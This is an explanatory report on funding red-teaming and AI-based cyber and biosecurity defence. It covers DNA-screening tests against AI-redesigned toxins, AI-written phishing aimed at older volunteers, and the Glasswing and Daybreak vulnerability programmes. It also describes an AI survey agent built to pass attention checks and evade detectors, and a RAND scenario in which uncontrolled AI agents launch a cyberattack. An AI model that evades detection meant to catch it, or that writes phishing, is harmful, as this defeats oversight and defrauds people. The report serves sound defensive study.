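A Microsoft-led project went through the whole cycle. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for anything dangerous. In late 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann set out to test whether this software could recognise toxins that AI had redesigned. They worked with the chief executives and chief scientists of two suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*.

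The researchers generated thousands of redesigned versions of a known toxin on a computer, and most of them might have passed the screening. They then brought in the makers of screening software and other specialists, who spent ten months confidentially developing a fix. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, the team distributed the fix to DNA suppliers around the world. When retested, the updated tools caught about 97% of the versions most likely to remain toxic. The researchers published their results in *Science* in October 2025.

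This is the best example so far of red-teaming that led to a measured improvement. But nobody made the redesigned toxins in a laboratory, so the researchers don't know how many would have worked. The repair also doesn't help with suppliers that don't screen their orders.

The adaptation window had already closed when the project began, because anyone could download many of the AI design tools for free. The team could gain time only by keeping the weakness secret until the repair was ready.

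### Tests of AI-written phishing

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested people instead of software. They recruited 108 older volunteers through a seniors' community and a computer club in California, and sent each one to three AI-written phishing emails, 268 in total. Twelve volunteers, about 11%, each clicked on one email.

With so few people, the true rate for similar volunteers could plausibly be anywhere from 6.5% to 18%. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual. On the other hand, clicking a link is only the first step in a fraud. One volunteer who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

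The 11% also depends on how many emails people received. Each email had about a 4.5% chance of success. If that chance stayed the same, someone who received 20 such emails would have about a 60% chance of clicking at least once. This matters because AI makes each extra message almost free.

The California test had no group that received emails written by people, so it couldn't show whether AI made the fraud more effective. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, with 101 participants in four groups. About 12% clicked on ordinary phishing emails, while 54% clicked on personalised emails, whether written by human experts or by AI. When a person helped the AI, the figure was 56%.

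Each group had only about 25 people, so AI could still be noticeably better or worse than the experts. But the gap between personalised and ordinary emails is too large to be due to chance. AI's main effect may be to make it practical for criminals to personalise every message.

### AI agents in online surveys

Governments, companies and researchers use online surveys to learn what people think and how they live. In 2025, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that could pose as a human respondent. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless or fake respondents. He wrote in the journal *PNAS* that such agents are a potential existential threat to online survey research.

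Westwood showed that an agent could complete a survey, but he didn't show that many agents were doing so. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that he mixed up three problems: people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them a link, and agents that stay undetected on a survey platform for months. The last would be much harder because a platform can check a respondent's identity, device and past behaviour. One of these critics works for the survey platform Prolific, and another used to advise it.

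Two large tests in 2026 measured how common the problem was. Andrew Gordon of Prolific and his colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They flagged 11% to 16% of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk as possible AI, and 1% or less on every other platform. But the flagged responses looked more like those of traditional survey bots, which follow a simple script, than those of AI agents. Differences in the quality of human answers were a much bigger problem.

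Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool. In a trial, the tool correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. But Westwood told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026) that outsiders couldn't verify the results because the company hadn't given them access to the tool.

In October, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published a more open test of seven platforms, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents. Some tests flagged many humans as AI, so the researchers used only the five that separated people from AI well. Even these flagged 2.4% of the in-person participants, so some respondents would probably be flagged even on a platform with no AI agents.

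| Source of responses | Respondents | Flagged as possible AI |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 100 | 41.0% |

Both teams found by far the worst results on Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers in July 2026, but they disagree about the other platforms. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can also flag people who look up answers or paste in text, which may partly explain the disagreement. Their figures are therefore better evidence of unreliable responses than of AI agents specifically.

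These responses can change a survey's findings. Mechanical Turk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as significantly more ethical than in-person respondents did. When the researchers removed the flagged responses, the difference was no longer significant.

The researchers also asked an expert who knew all their tests to build an agent that could evade them. The agent was never caught, but it cost $6.23 per survey, while a respondent earned $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such agents are unlikely to be common, because nobody could make money with them. That is reasonable for ordinary fraud, but somebody who wanted to distort a poll might pay $623 for 100 false responses. The cost could also drop below $1 in about nine months if it fell at the 13-fold yearly rate that Roodman and Bye measured.

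### Tabletop exercises

Some events are too large or dangerous to simulate on real systems, so organisations rehearse them in tabletop exercises. RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of these exercises called "Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person).

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour game in which 10 to 16 people with relevant experience play senior US officials who must advise the president. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, they first face a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. A week later in the game, they learn that AI agents beyond anyone's control are behind it.

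In four runs, participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so they put a high priority on finding out quickly who was responsible. They also wanted experts who could quickly analyse a hostile AI, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a response plan written in advance.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. The scenario was a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped to design. Participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which SecureBio is trying to build. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) uses five more exercises to study what businesses and civil society could do when governments are too slow.

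These exercises are cheap and quick to repeat. By October 2025, RAND's Rich Girven had counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* gives a total in the hundreds. But the exercises mostly record what experts think they would need. The people who write a scenario decide how powerful the AI is, so the exercise can't show how likely such a crisis is or whether a proposed defence would work.

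Organisers could learn more by checking the participants' assumptions afterwards. If participants decide to move hospitals to a backup communication system, the organisers can call ten hospitals the next morning and ask whether they have one. They could also time how long the group takes to work out who has the authority to shut down an infected network, then repeat the exercise after the government has written a plan.

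### Testing with legal authority in finance

Finance has a system of regular testing that other sectors could copy. The Bank of England introduced CBEST in 2014 to test how well important financial firms withstand cyberattacks. Specialists first study which attackers are likely to target a firm and how those attackers operate. Approved testers then use the same methods on the firm's live systems, while only a few people at the firm know about the test. Afterwards, the firm agrees on a repair plan with its regulators, who can check that it makes the repairs.

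The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, EU law has required selected financial firms to carry out such tests, normally at least once every three years, and the firms pay for them.

Because regulators have authority over banks, a bank can't refuse a test for fear of an embarrassing result, and it can't easily ignore the findings. Its rivals face the same costs. The details stay private, but regulators can warn the whole industry about weaknesses they see repeatedly. A local election office or a small hospital usually has no such system, even though it may be easier to attack.

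CBEST and TIBER-EU mainly test one firm at a time, so they can miss a failure that affects many firms together. For example, ten banks might all use the same AI service to check payments for fraud, and all plan to switch to the same backup supplier if it fails. If that supplier can take on only three banks at short notice, each bank would pass a test on its own, and only a joint test of all ten would reveal the shortage.

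In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to run AI-specific stress tests, which could find this kind of weakness. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reported that the committee wanted the tests to prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems. The committee accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach.

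Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told UK lawmakers that an AI-specific market stress test would be valuable, according to Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026). The Bank and the FCA promised to consider the lawmakers' recommendations carefully. The Treasury announced two "AI Champions", from Starling Bank and Lloyds Banking Group, to help firms adopt AI safely, which may be useful but does not replace a stress test.

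The regulators' formal replies came out on 16 April (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). In the Bank's letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Breeden, the deputy governor responsible for financial stability, rejected the "wait and see" description and called the Bank's approach proactive. The Bank could settle the disagreement by running a stress test and publishing the combined results.

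A realistic test would also need information from the companies that supply the AI. UK law already lets the Bank and the FCA investigate critical suppliers, including AI and cloud companies. But the government decides which suppliers the law covers (Lewis Silkin, *Treasury Select Committee says that current approach to AI in financial services*, 2026).

### How many people a test needs

A small test can find a weakness, but showing that a repair works often takes a much larger test. For example, a charity might want to know whether an hour of training reduces the share of older people who click on a phishing email from 11% to 5%. It would randomly divide volunteers into two groups, train one, and send both the same emails.

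Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect where there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly:

7.85 × (0.11 × 0.89 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.11 − 0.05)² ≈ 317

The 7.85 comes from the choice of 5% and 80%. The part in brackets reflects how much the results vary by chance, and the last part is the square of the difference the charity hopes to find. A slightly more exact formula gives about 320 people in each group, or 640 in total, which is six times as many as Heiding and Lermen recruited. If the charity expected a quarter of the volunteers to drop out, it would need to start with about 430 in each group.

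If recruiting, training and following up cost $60 a person, and staff cost another $60,000, the test would cost just under $100,000. This is more than the average cash grant in OpenAI's policy programme, but only about 5% of the Societal Resilience Fund's $2 million, so that fund could have paid for a proper test of its own training.

Smaller improvements are much harder to detect. If training reduced the click rate only to 8%, the charity would need about 1,500 people in each group. It would need nearly 15,000 in each if the rate fell only to 10%. A funder with a small budget should therefore test measures that could make a large difference, or join other funders in one big study. Several small studies may each find no effect only because they included too few people.

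### Consent and disclosure

Most people would object to a stranger trying to trick them, even for research. In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in a Reddit debate forum without telling its users. The moderators complained, and the researchers decided not to publish the results.

Heiding and Lermen's test shows a better way to do this. Their volunteers agreed to take part in a study on emails but didn't know which messages were part of it. A page explaining the study appeared as soon as anyone clicked. An ethics board had approved the plan, and the testers took no money or bank details, according to the Reuters report in Carrier Management (2025). Asking for consent may make people more careful, so the results may underestimate the danger, but asking still seems worthwhile.

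An organisation's leaders can consent to a test without warning every employee. They should also promise not to punish anyone who fails it, because if staff lose their jobs over a test, their colleagues may hide real mistakes.

Publishing a detailed account of a weakness can help an attacker, but if researchers reveal too little, nobody can check their work. *Science* rejected the first version of the DNA screening paper because it was too vague to reproduce, according to The Tech (2025). Rothschild and colleagues similarly criticise Westwood for withholding the code for his survey agent.

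Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the DNA researchers' compromise. The researchers published their main findings and sorted the data and software into levels by how dangerous they might be. Scientists who want the sensitive material apply to IBBIS, a nonprofit for safe biological research. An expert committee checks who they are and why they need it, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently, and the arrangement allows the information to be released once the risk has passed. Westwood's critics could have checked his code under a similar arrangement.

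Testers also need to agree on when to publish. Under the CERT Coordination Center's usual 45-day limit, the weakness in DNA screening would have become public long before the ten-month repair was finished. Without a deadline, however, a company could postpone a repair indefinitely. A sensible agreement would set a publication date at the start and allow more time only if the company could show progress.

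### When a test achieves nothing

Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) warns that red-teaming works badly when people disagree about what counts as success, or when an organisation wants a seal of approval. The warning was about AI models, but it applies equally to institutions. Testers can easily count how many people clicked on an email, but measuring whether an election office is "trustworthy" is much harder unless everyone first agrees on what that means.

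A good result also covers only the attacks the testers tried. An office that resists a cloned voice may still fall for a forged document. If it advertises that it passed, its staff and the public may become less careful, which is another form of moral hazard.

Often a test finds problems but nobody has the money to fix them. A town with one computer technician may already know that its backups are poor, so another report will only add to the technician's work. RAND's participants asked for secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure, which would cost far more than a two-hour exercise.

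A funder can budget for repairs and a retest from the start, along with the first test. Out of a hypothetical $1 million, it might set aside $250,000 for the first test, $600,000 for repairs and $150,000 for the retest. It would find fewer weaknesses than if it spent everything on testing, but it would fix more of them.

### Who pays for this work

The funders of these tests have different interests in the results. Microsoft led the DNA project and endowed the system for sharing the project's data. Prolific paid for a study of whether its own industry had a problem. Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters journalists, who helped recruit volunteers, but neither side paid the other. Banks pay for CBEST tests because their regulators expect them to.

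RAND pays for its exercises from its own income and from gifts. The donors include Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn. RAND says they have no influence over its findings.

Some wider programmes also fund testing. The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio covers attempts to evade SecureBio's virus detection system, and the British research agency ARIA is funding a red team for verified software. The UK AI Security Institute's research grants could support tests of infrastructure.

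A bank's self-interest gives it good reason to want an honest test, because it will lose money if a real attacker gets in. A survey platform may be more tempted to play down a problem, because its customers could leave. Funders with a stake in the result can make it more credible by letting outsiders repeat the test, as Zhang and colleagues did by publishing their data and materials.

Philanthropic money would probably do the most good where no regulator requires testing and the organisation can't afford it, as with many election offices, small hospitals and water utilities. A shared team could test many of them with the same methods and compare the results. It would need to set aside some of its budget for repairs and get legal permission from hundreds of owners to attack their systems.

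## Defensive AI: what the money buys and where it stalls

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together offered defenders up to $1.1 billion, mostly as free or discounted use of their own models. These models find software flaws far faster than people do. But a flaw stays dangerous until somebody writes a fix and the owners of the affected computers install it. Much less of the money pays for that work.

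### From a flaw to an installed fix

Imagine a free software library, a piece of reusable code, that reads image files. A medical company has built it into its scanners, and a hospital owns one of them. The library has a flaw that lets an attacker take over any machine that opens a specially made image. Protecting the hospital takes six steps:

| Step | What happens | What is scarce |
|---|---|---|
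| Discovery | A model reads the code and reports a possible flaw | AI, though it is getting cheaper |
| Verification | An expert reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is | Skilled labour |
| Disclosure | The expert privately tells the library's maintainers, the people who look after its code | Skilled labour and trust |
| Patch | The maintainers write or review a fix, test it and publish it | Skilled labour, and authority over the code |
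| Product update | The medical company adds the fixed library to its scanner software | Skilled labour, and authority over the product |
| Installation | The hospital takes the scanner out of use and updates it | Staff time, and authority to interrupt care |

AI can also help after a vulnerability is found, for example by drafting a patch. But a library's maintainers still have to accept the change, and a hospital still has to decide when it can take its scanner offline for an update.

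Finding flaws faster can slow down repairs. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they have to read every report, including the wrong ones. Valsorda (2026), an open-source developer, argues that outside reports used to deserve a quick answer because they contained rare insight. Now anyone, including the maintainers, can run a capable model. He thinks the hard part is judging which reports are real, and that outsiders can't help much with this unless the maintainers already trust them.

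Publishing a fix also gives attackers information they can use to build an attack, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox's fixes. A hospital that waits a month to update may therefore be in more danger after the patch comes out than before.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview before similar models became widely available. Its launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software.

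Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models and donated $4 million in cash, according to *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026). Of the cash, which was meant to help people handle the findings, $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), two security programmes within the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits were worth up to 25 times as much as the cash.

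The partners mostly searched their own software. By 22 May, about 50 of them had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

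Anthropic separately used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 23,019 possible flaws. Experts, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those that the model had rated high or critical in severity. They confirmed that 91% were real, but that only 62% were high or critical.

Few of these open-source flaws had a fix. By its own public count at the time, Anthropic had privately reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 projects and knew of patches for 97, about 6% (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*).

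Companies that owned their code fixed it much faster. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. Anthropic attributes this largely to customers repairing their own software, while open-source fixes usually have to go through volunteers. The customers had the authority to change the code and the staff to do it.

### The count since May

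According to updated figures on Anthropic's dashboard (2026), the share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled between May and November, but the number without one tripled.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
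| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The real backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because some reports are mistaken and Anthropic doesn't hear about every fix.

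Many more findings have not reached maintainers. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had gone to maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates or flaws that a maintainer would be unlikely to fix. Anthropic says human review limits the pace.

It sent another 3,225 findings, 63% of all the reports, directly to maintainers without an independent check, sometimes at their request. Skipping the check warns maintainers sooner but leaves them to work out whether the finding is right.

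### Doubts about the results

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days it normally allows before making a flaw public. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the company misses those fixes. Its reports were also adding to the workload of already overworked maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

Timing can no longer explain most of the gap. By 2 November, every report in the May count was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had been for those reports, which is very unlikely, about 60% of the May reports would still have had no known patch. Some may have been fixed quietly, but the shortage of maintainers' time now looks like the main problem.

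In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that almost nothing had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws.

Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details, since they would help attackers. It has tried to make its claims checkable later by publishing a hash of each finding, which is a short code calculated from the text. Nobody can work out the text from the code, but changing even one letter would produce a different code. When Anthropic publishes a finding, outsiders can confirm that it matches the earlier hash. Until then, they can't tell whether the flaw is real or serious.

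Schneier gave no evidence for his claim about other models. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, but those attacks test the ability to attack networks more than the ability to find flaws. Anthropic itself says that many widely available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. A cheaper model may therefore find most of the flaws a funder needs found.

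VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, made a more detailed check about five months into the project. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while Anthropic's detailed ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, which may explain some of the difference.

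Garrity also found that Claude exaggerates how serious flaws are. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. A maintainer who trusts Claude's ratings may waste scarce time by dropping other work for a minor bug. In 18 cases, somebody had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Garrity says the published numbers don't add up, but still considers AI a valuable tool for finding flaws.

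His success rate is much lower than Anthropic's because he counts fixes as a share of everything the models found. Maintainers had fixed 0.8% of those findings. Neither company measures how many computers run the fixed software, which determines how many people are safer.

### Paying for maintainers' time

In March 2026, three weeks before Glasswing began, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers cope with AI-written reports. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money, which came from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic also donated $2.5 million to the same two programmes under Glasswing, but the announcements don't make clear whether this is in addition to the $12.5 million.

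Alpha-Omega spends part of its funds on AI Security Engineers in Residence, specialists who help maintainers handle the large number of reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux operating system, said grants alone would not solve the problem. He wanted OpenSSF's projects to help overworked maintainers sort and process the reports.

There is little public evidence of what the $12.5 million has achieved. The Linux Foundation set no target for the number of reports handled or flaws fixed. Alpha-Omega had earlier made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million, an average of almost $300,000. Amazon, one of its donors, credits it with helping to fix critical flaws in Node.js and PyPI, which many programmers rely on. Woeste (2026) of OSTIF, a nonprofit that works with Alpha-Omega on open-source security, reported record productivity this year and a new full-time project manager.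 These signs are encouraging, but a count of installed fixes would be more useful.

OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme provides human labour as well as AI. Experts at the security company Trail of Bits check the model's findings, then develop and test fixes before the maintainers review them. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the programme had identified 1,885 issues in 65 projects and produced 661 patches. Maintainers had accepted 458 patches, equal to 69% of those produced and 24% of the issues identified. Trail of Bits gives similar totals of 2,036 potential bugs and 466 merged fixes.

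Maintainers have therefore accepted fixes for about twice the share of findings that they did under Glasswing. The two programmes chose different projects and count findings differently, so the shares are not directly comparable, but the difference is consistent with maintainers handling a tested fix more quickly than a report. OpenAI values its support for open-source security at $17 million, but this figure also combines credits with direct help.

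By a rough estimate, paying people to clear the Glasswing backlog would be affordable. If each of the 4,458 unpatched flaws needs 10 hours of expert work, and an engineer works 1,600 hours a year at a cost of $250,000, the job would take about 28 engineers one year and cost $7 million, or 7% of the value of Glasswing's credits.

The maintainers would still have to approve the fixes. If each fix took an hour to review, they would need about six and a half hours per project on average. A few large projects would get most of the work, so their maintainers would need much more time than that. Funders could pay those maintainers directly and let them choose which outside engineers to work with.

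### OpenAI's $1 billion offer

OpenAI launched Daybreak for Frontline Defenders on 3 September 2026. It aims for recipients to use the $1 billion of subsidised access within six months, by early March 2027. The offer is for organisations with limited security resources, starting in the United States:

- water, wastewater and electricity providers
- state and local governments
- community and regional banks
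- nonprofits and open-source maintainers

Recipients of OpenAI's Daybreak credits can use the models to review old code, investigate suspicious activity, and develop and test fixes. Daybreak Blue covers common defensive work, while Daybreak Red offers more specialised models to approved organisations. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* does not guarantee that applicants will receive anything.

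Water utilities need better cyber defenses. In July 2026, attackers with suspected links to Iran hit water utilities in at least 12 US states, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In many cases they locked operators out of their networks, and several places temporarily lost water. OpenAI responded by offering up to $1 million in credits and help.

The public figures don't show how much of the $1 billion anyone has used. OpenAI said at the launch that 2,000 organisations and workspaces already had access to Daybreak, but these included security companies and law enforcement agencies, and they had joined before the new offer. Utilities from 40 states and the District of Columbia attended an OpenAI meeting that week, but as Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out, this only shows attendance.

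A six-month pilot with MS-ISAC, the information-sharing centre that lost its federal funding, will train an initial group of public bodies and water systems. OpenAI has not said how large the group is. Later in September, OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government to protect civilian infrastructure.

Using $1 billion in six months means using about $5.5 million a day. If 2,000 organisations shared the money equally, each would get $500,000, far more than a small water utility could use. If 20,000 shared it, each would get $50,000, but OpenAI would have to approve and train about 110 organisations a day. The company may miss its target or give most of the access to larger users. A slower programme that reached small utilities would probably do more good.

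The utilities also need expertise that a model can't supply. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* notes that many lack workers who know how to protect physical systems such as pumps and valves. A model might suggest a sensible change to a control system, but someone who knows the plant has to decide whether the change could cut off the water.

### What a dollar of credits is worth

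The same grant of credits can be valued in several ways. Suppose a city-owned water utility receives $100,000 of credits at OpenAI's standard prices. It uses only 60% of them before they expire, and each dollar's worth it uses costs OpenAI 40 cents to supply.

The utility could also have bought the access at a discount. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), verified US government bodies can buy Daybreak Blue at half price through 2028 but pay the standard price for Daybreak Red.

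Suppose the credits reveal 20 serious flaws, and fixing each would reduce the utility's expected losses by $4,000. Its only technician has time to fix three. With another $30,000 in cash, the utility could hire a contractor to fix the other 17.

| Measure, in this hypothetical case | Amount |
|---|---|
| Face value of the credits | $100,000 |
| Credits used, at the standard price | $60,000 |
| Price of the same use with the government discount | $30,000 |
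| Cost to OpenAI | $24,000 |
| Value to the utility with its existing staff | $12,000 |
| Value to the utility with a $30,000 contractor | $80,000 |

An announcement could accurately call this a $100,000 gift, though it cost OpenAI $24,000 and was worth $12,000 to the utility. The extra $30,000 for labour raises the benefit by $68,000. Credits and cash are worth more together than separately, so a funder should ask what the recipient already has before valuing either.

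The cost to the company also changes over time. If its computers would otherwise be idle, supplying the credits may cost little more than electricity. If paying customers are waiting for the same computers, the cost includes lost sales. Some recipients may later become customers, which would reduce the net cost or even make the offer profitable. These variations don't make the help less useful, but they are a reason not to count $1 billion in credits as $1 billion in donations.

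To compare programmes, a funder could ask companies to report the credits used, the lowest price recipients could have paid, and the number of fixes installed. Companies already have the usage data, so the credits used would be easy to publish.

### Depending on one supplier

Credits tie the recipient to the company that issues them. A utility might build its security checks around Daybreak, then face a bill it can't afford when the subsidy ends. Forrester's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model* says it is common to hear of subscription budgets running out in a single day, and that security buyers know less about the cost of models than buyers of programming tools do. A small town would have more trouble absorbing one expensive month than a large company would.

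Switching products may not help if they all use the same model. More than 35 products and services from OpenAI's partners include its Daybreak models. If those models consistently missed one kind of flaw, a town could buy two of these products and still miss it. A long outage could also disable many defenders at once.

Security tools often have access to sensitive code and settings, so they need limits too, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. A utility can reduce the risk by giving an AI system a copy of its settings to examine and letting only a person change the real ones.

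Funders could offer credits that recipients can spend with any of several approved companies. Recipients could keep their findings and tests in formats that other tools can read, and check their most important results with a different model. This check need not be expensive, since some open-weight models are very cheap to use. An open-weight model also keeps working if its developer shuts down, as long as someone can run it.

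### Prizes, and software with fewer flaws

In the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran with ARPA-H from 2023 to 2025, each team's system had to find and patch planted flaws in real open-source programs without human help. DARPA reported that the systems in the final found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

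The finalists patched 80% of the planted flaws they found, while 12% of the flaws reported under Glasswing were patched. The main difference is that the finalists' patches needed no maintainer's approval, and counted if they passed the organisers' tests. A maintainer must also consider whether a patch breaks something for users or makes the code harder to maintain.

General-purpose models have since made much of the contest's technology look dated, but the prize money helped build skills still in use. Trail of Bits, which won $3 million for second place, now runs Patch the Planet with OpenAI. The finalists also agreed to publish their systems as open source so other defenders could build on them.

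Writing software without certain flaws avoids the long process between discovering a flaw and installing its fix. Engineers can do this with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a particular property. The proof covers every possible input, even when there are too many to test. A program that accepts a 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and trying a billion of them every second would take nearly 600 years.

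Such proofs used to take so much expert labour that few organisations could afford them. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, which would cost $5 million at $250,000 per person-year. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it had found. A computer can check every step of the proofs, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them.

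The results could matter a great deal because most of the publicly listed flaws on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors. These occur when a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, which can let an attacker take control. Proofs can rule out all such errors in the code they cover.

But each proof covers only a stated property under stated conditions. In one of Anthropic's examples, the proofs show that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as they do only one thing at a time. A program that handles memory perfectly can still give a patient's records to the wrong person if its designers wrote the access rules badly.

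Through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds "Blue Teams" that use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and ARIA also funds a central red team to attack each finished system. The red team can look for mistakes that a proof doesn't cover, such as a false assumption about how people will use the software. Because the same team attacks every system, the builders can't choose a lenient tester.

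The programme's £59 million budget also covers other research, and ARIA expects to fund only a few projects through the current call. Applicants need a credible route to real-world use. That is sensible because a verified component protects nobody until companies put it in their products and customers install those products, and many organisations keep old equipment for decades.

### Biology needs factories as well as models

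OpenAI has a similar programme for biological threats, described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. The company pays for selected developers to use GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences research model, and gives them technical support. One early user, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens DNA orders by what each sequence would do, so it can catch dangerous designs that look unfamiliar.

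OpenAI is also giving access to government partners and research bodies. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying how AI can help design medical treatments, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model to screen altered enzymes faster. CEPI, the vaccine coalition, wants to develop vaccines within 100 days of identifying a new threat. OpenAI has given no dollar value for the programme, and these early descriptions mostly cover plans.

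Its investments in the startups Valthos and Red Queen Bio support similar work, from detecting threats to designing countermeasures. Equity can pay for the scientists and computing that a young company needs. But Red Queen Bio's seed round, which OpenAI led, raised $15 million from all investors. That would cover only a small part of the cost of a vaccine factory, and a private investor has little reason to build one that stands idle between pandemics.

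Design is often a small part of the delay. Scientists designed the first COVID-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic code in January 2020, but large-scale vaccination didn't begin until December. Most of that time went on testing the vaccines and preparing to make them. If a future vaccine took 300 days, including 10 for design, an AI that made design instantaneous would save about 3% of the time. AI could save more by helping to plan trials or improve production, but regulators would still need evidence from people who had taken the vaccine, and manufacturers would still have to produce the doses.

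Masks and air-cleaning equipment can protect people while they wait. They work against many viruses, so a government can buy them before it knows what the next threat will be. A hypothetical city that gave each of its 20,000 essential workers one disposable mask a day for 120 days would need to store 2.4 million masks. Giving each worker a $30 reusable mask instead would cost $600,000, plus replacement filters, and the masks would take up much less space.

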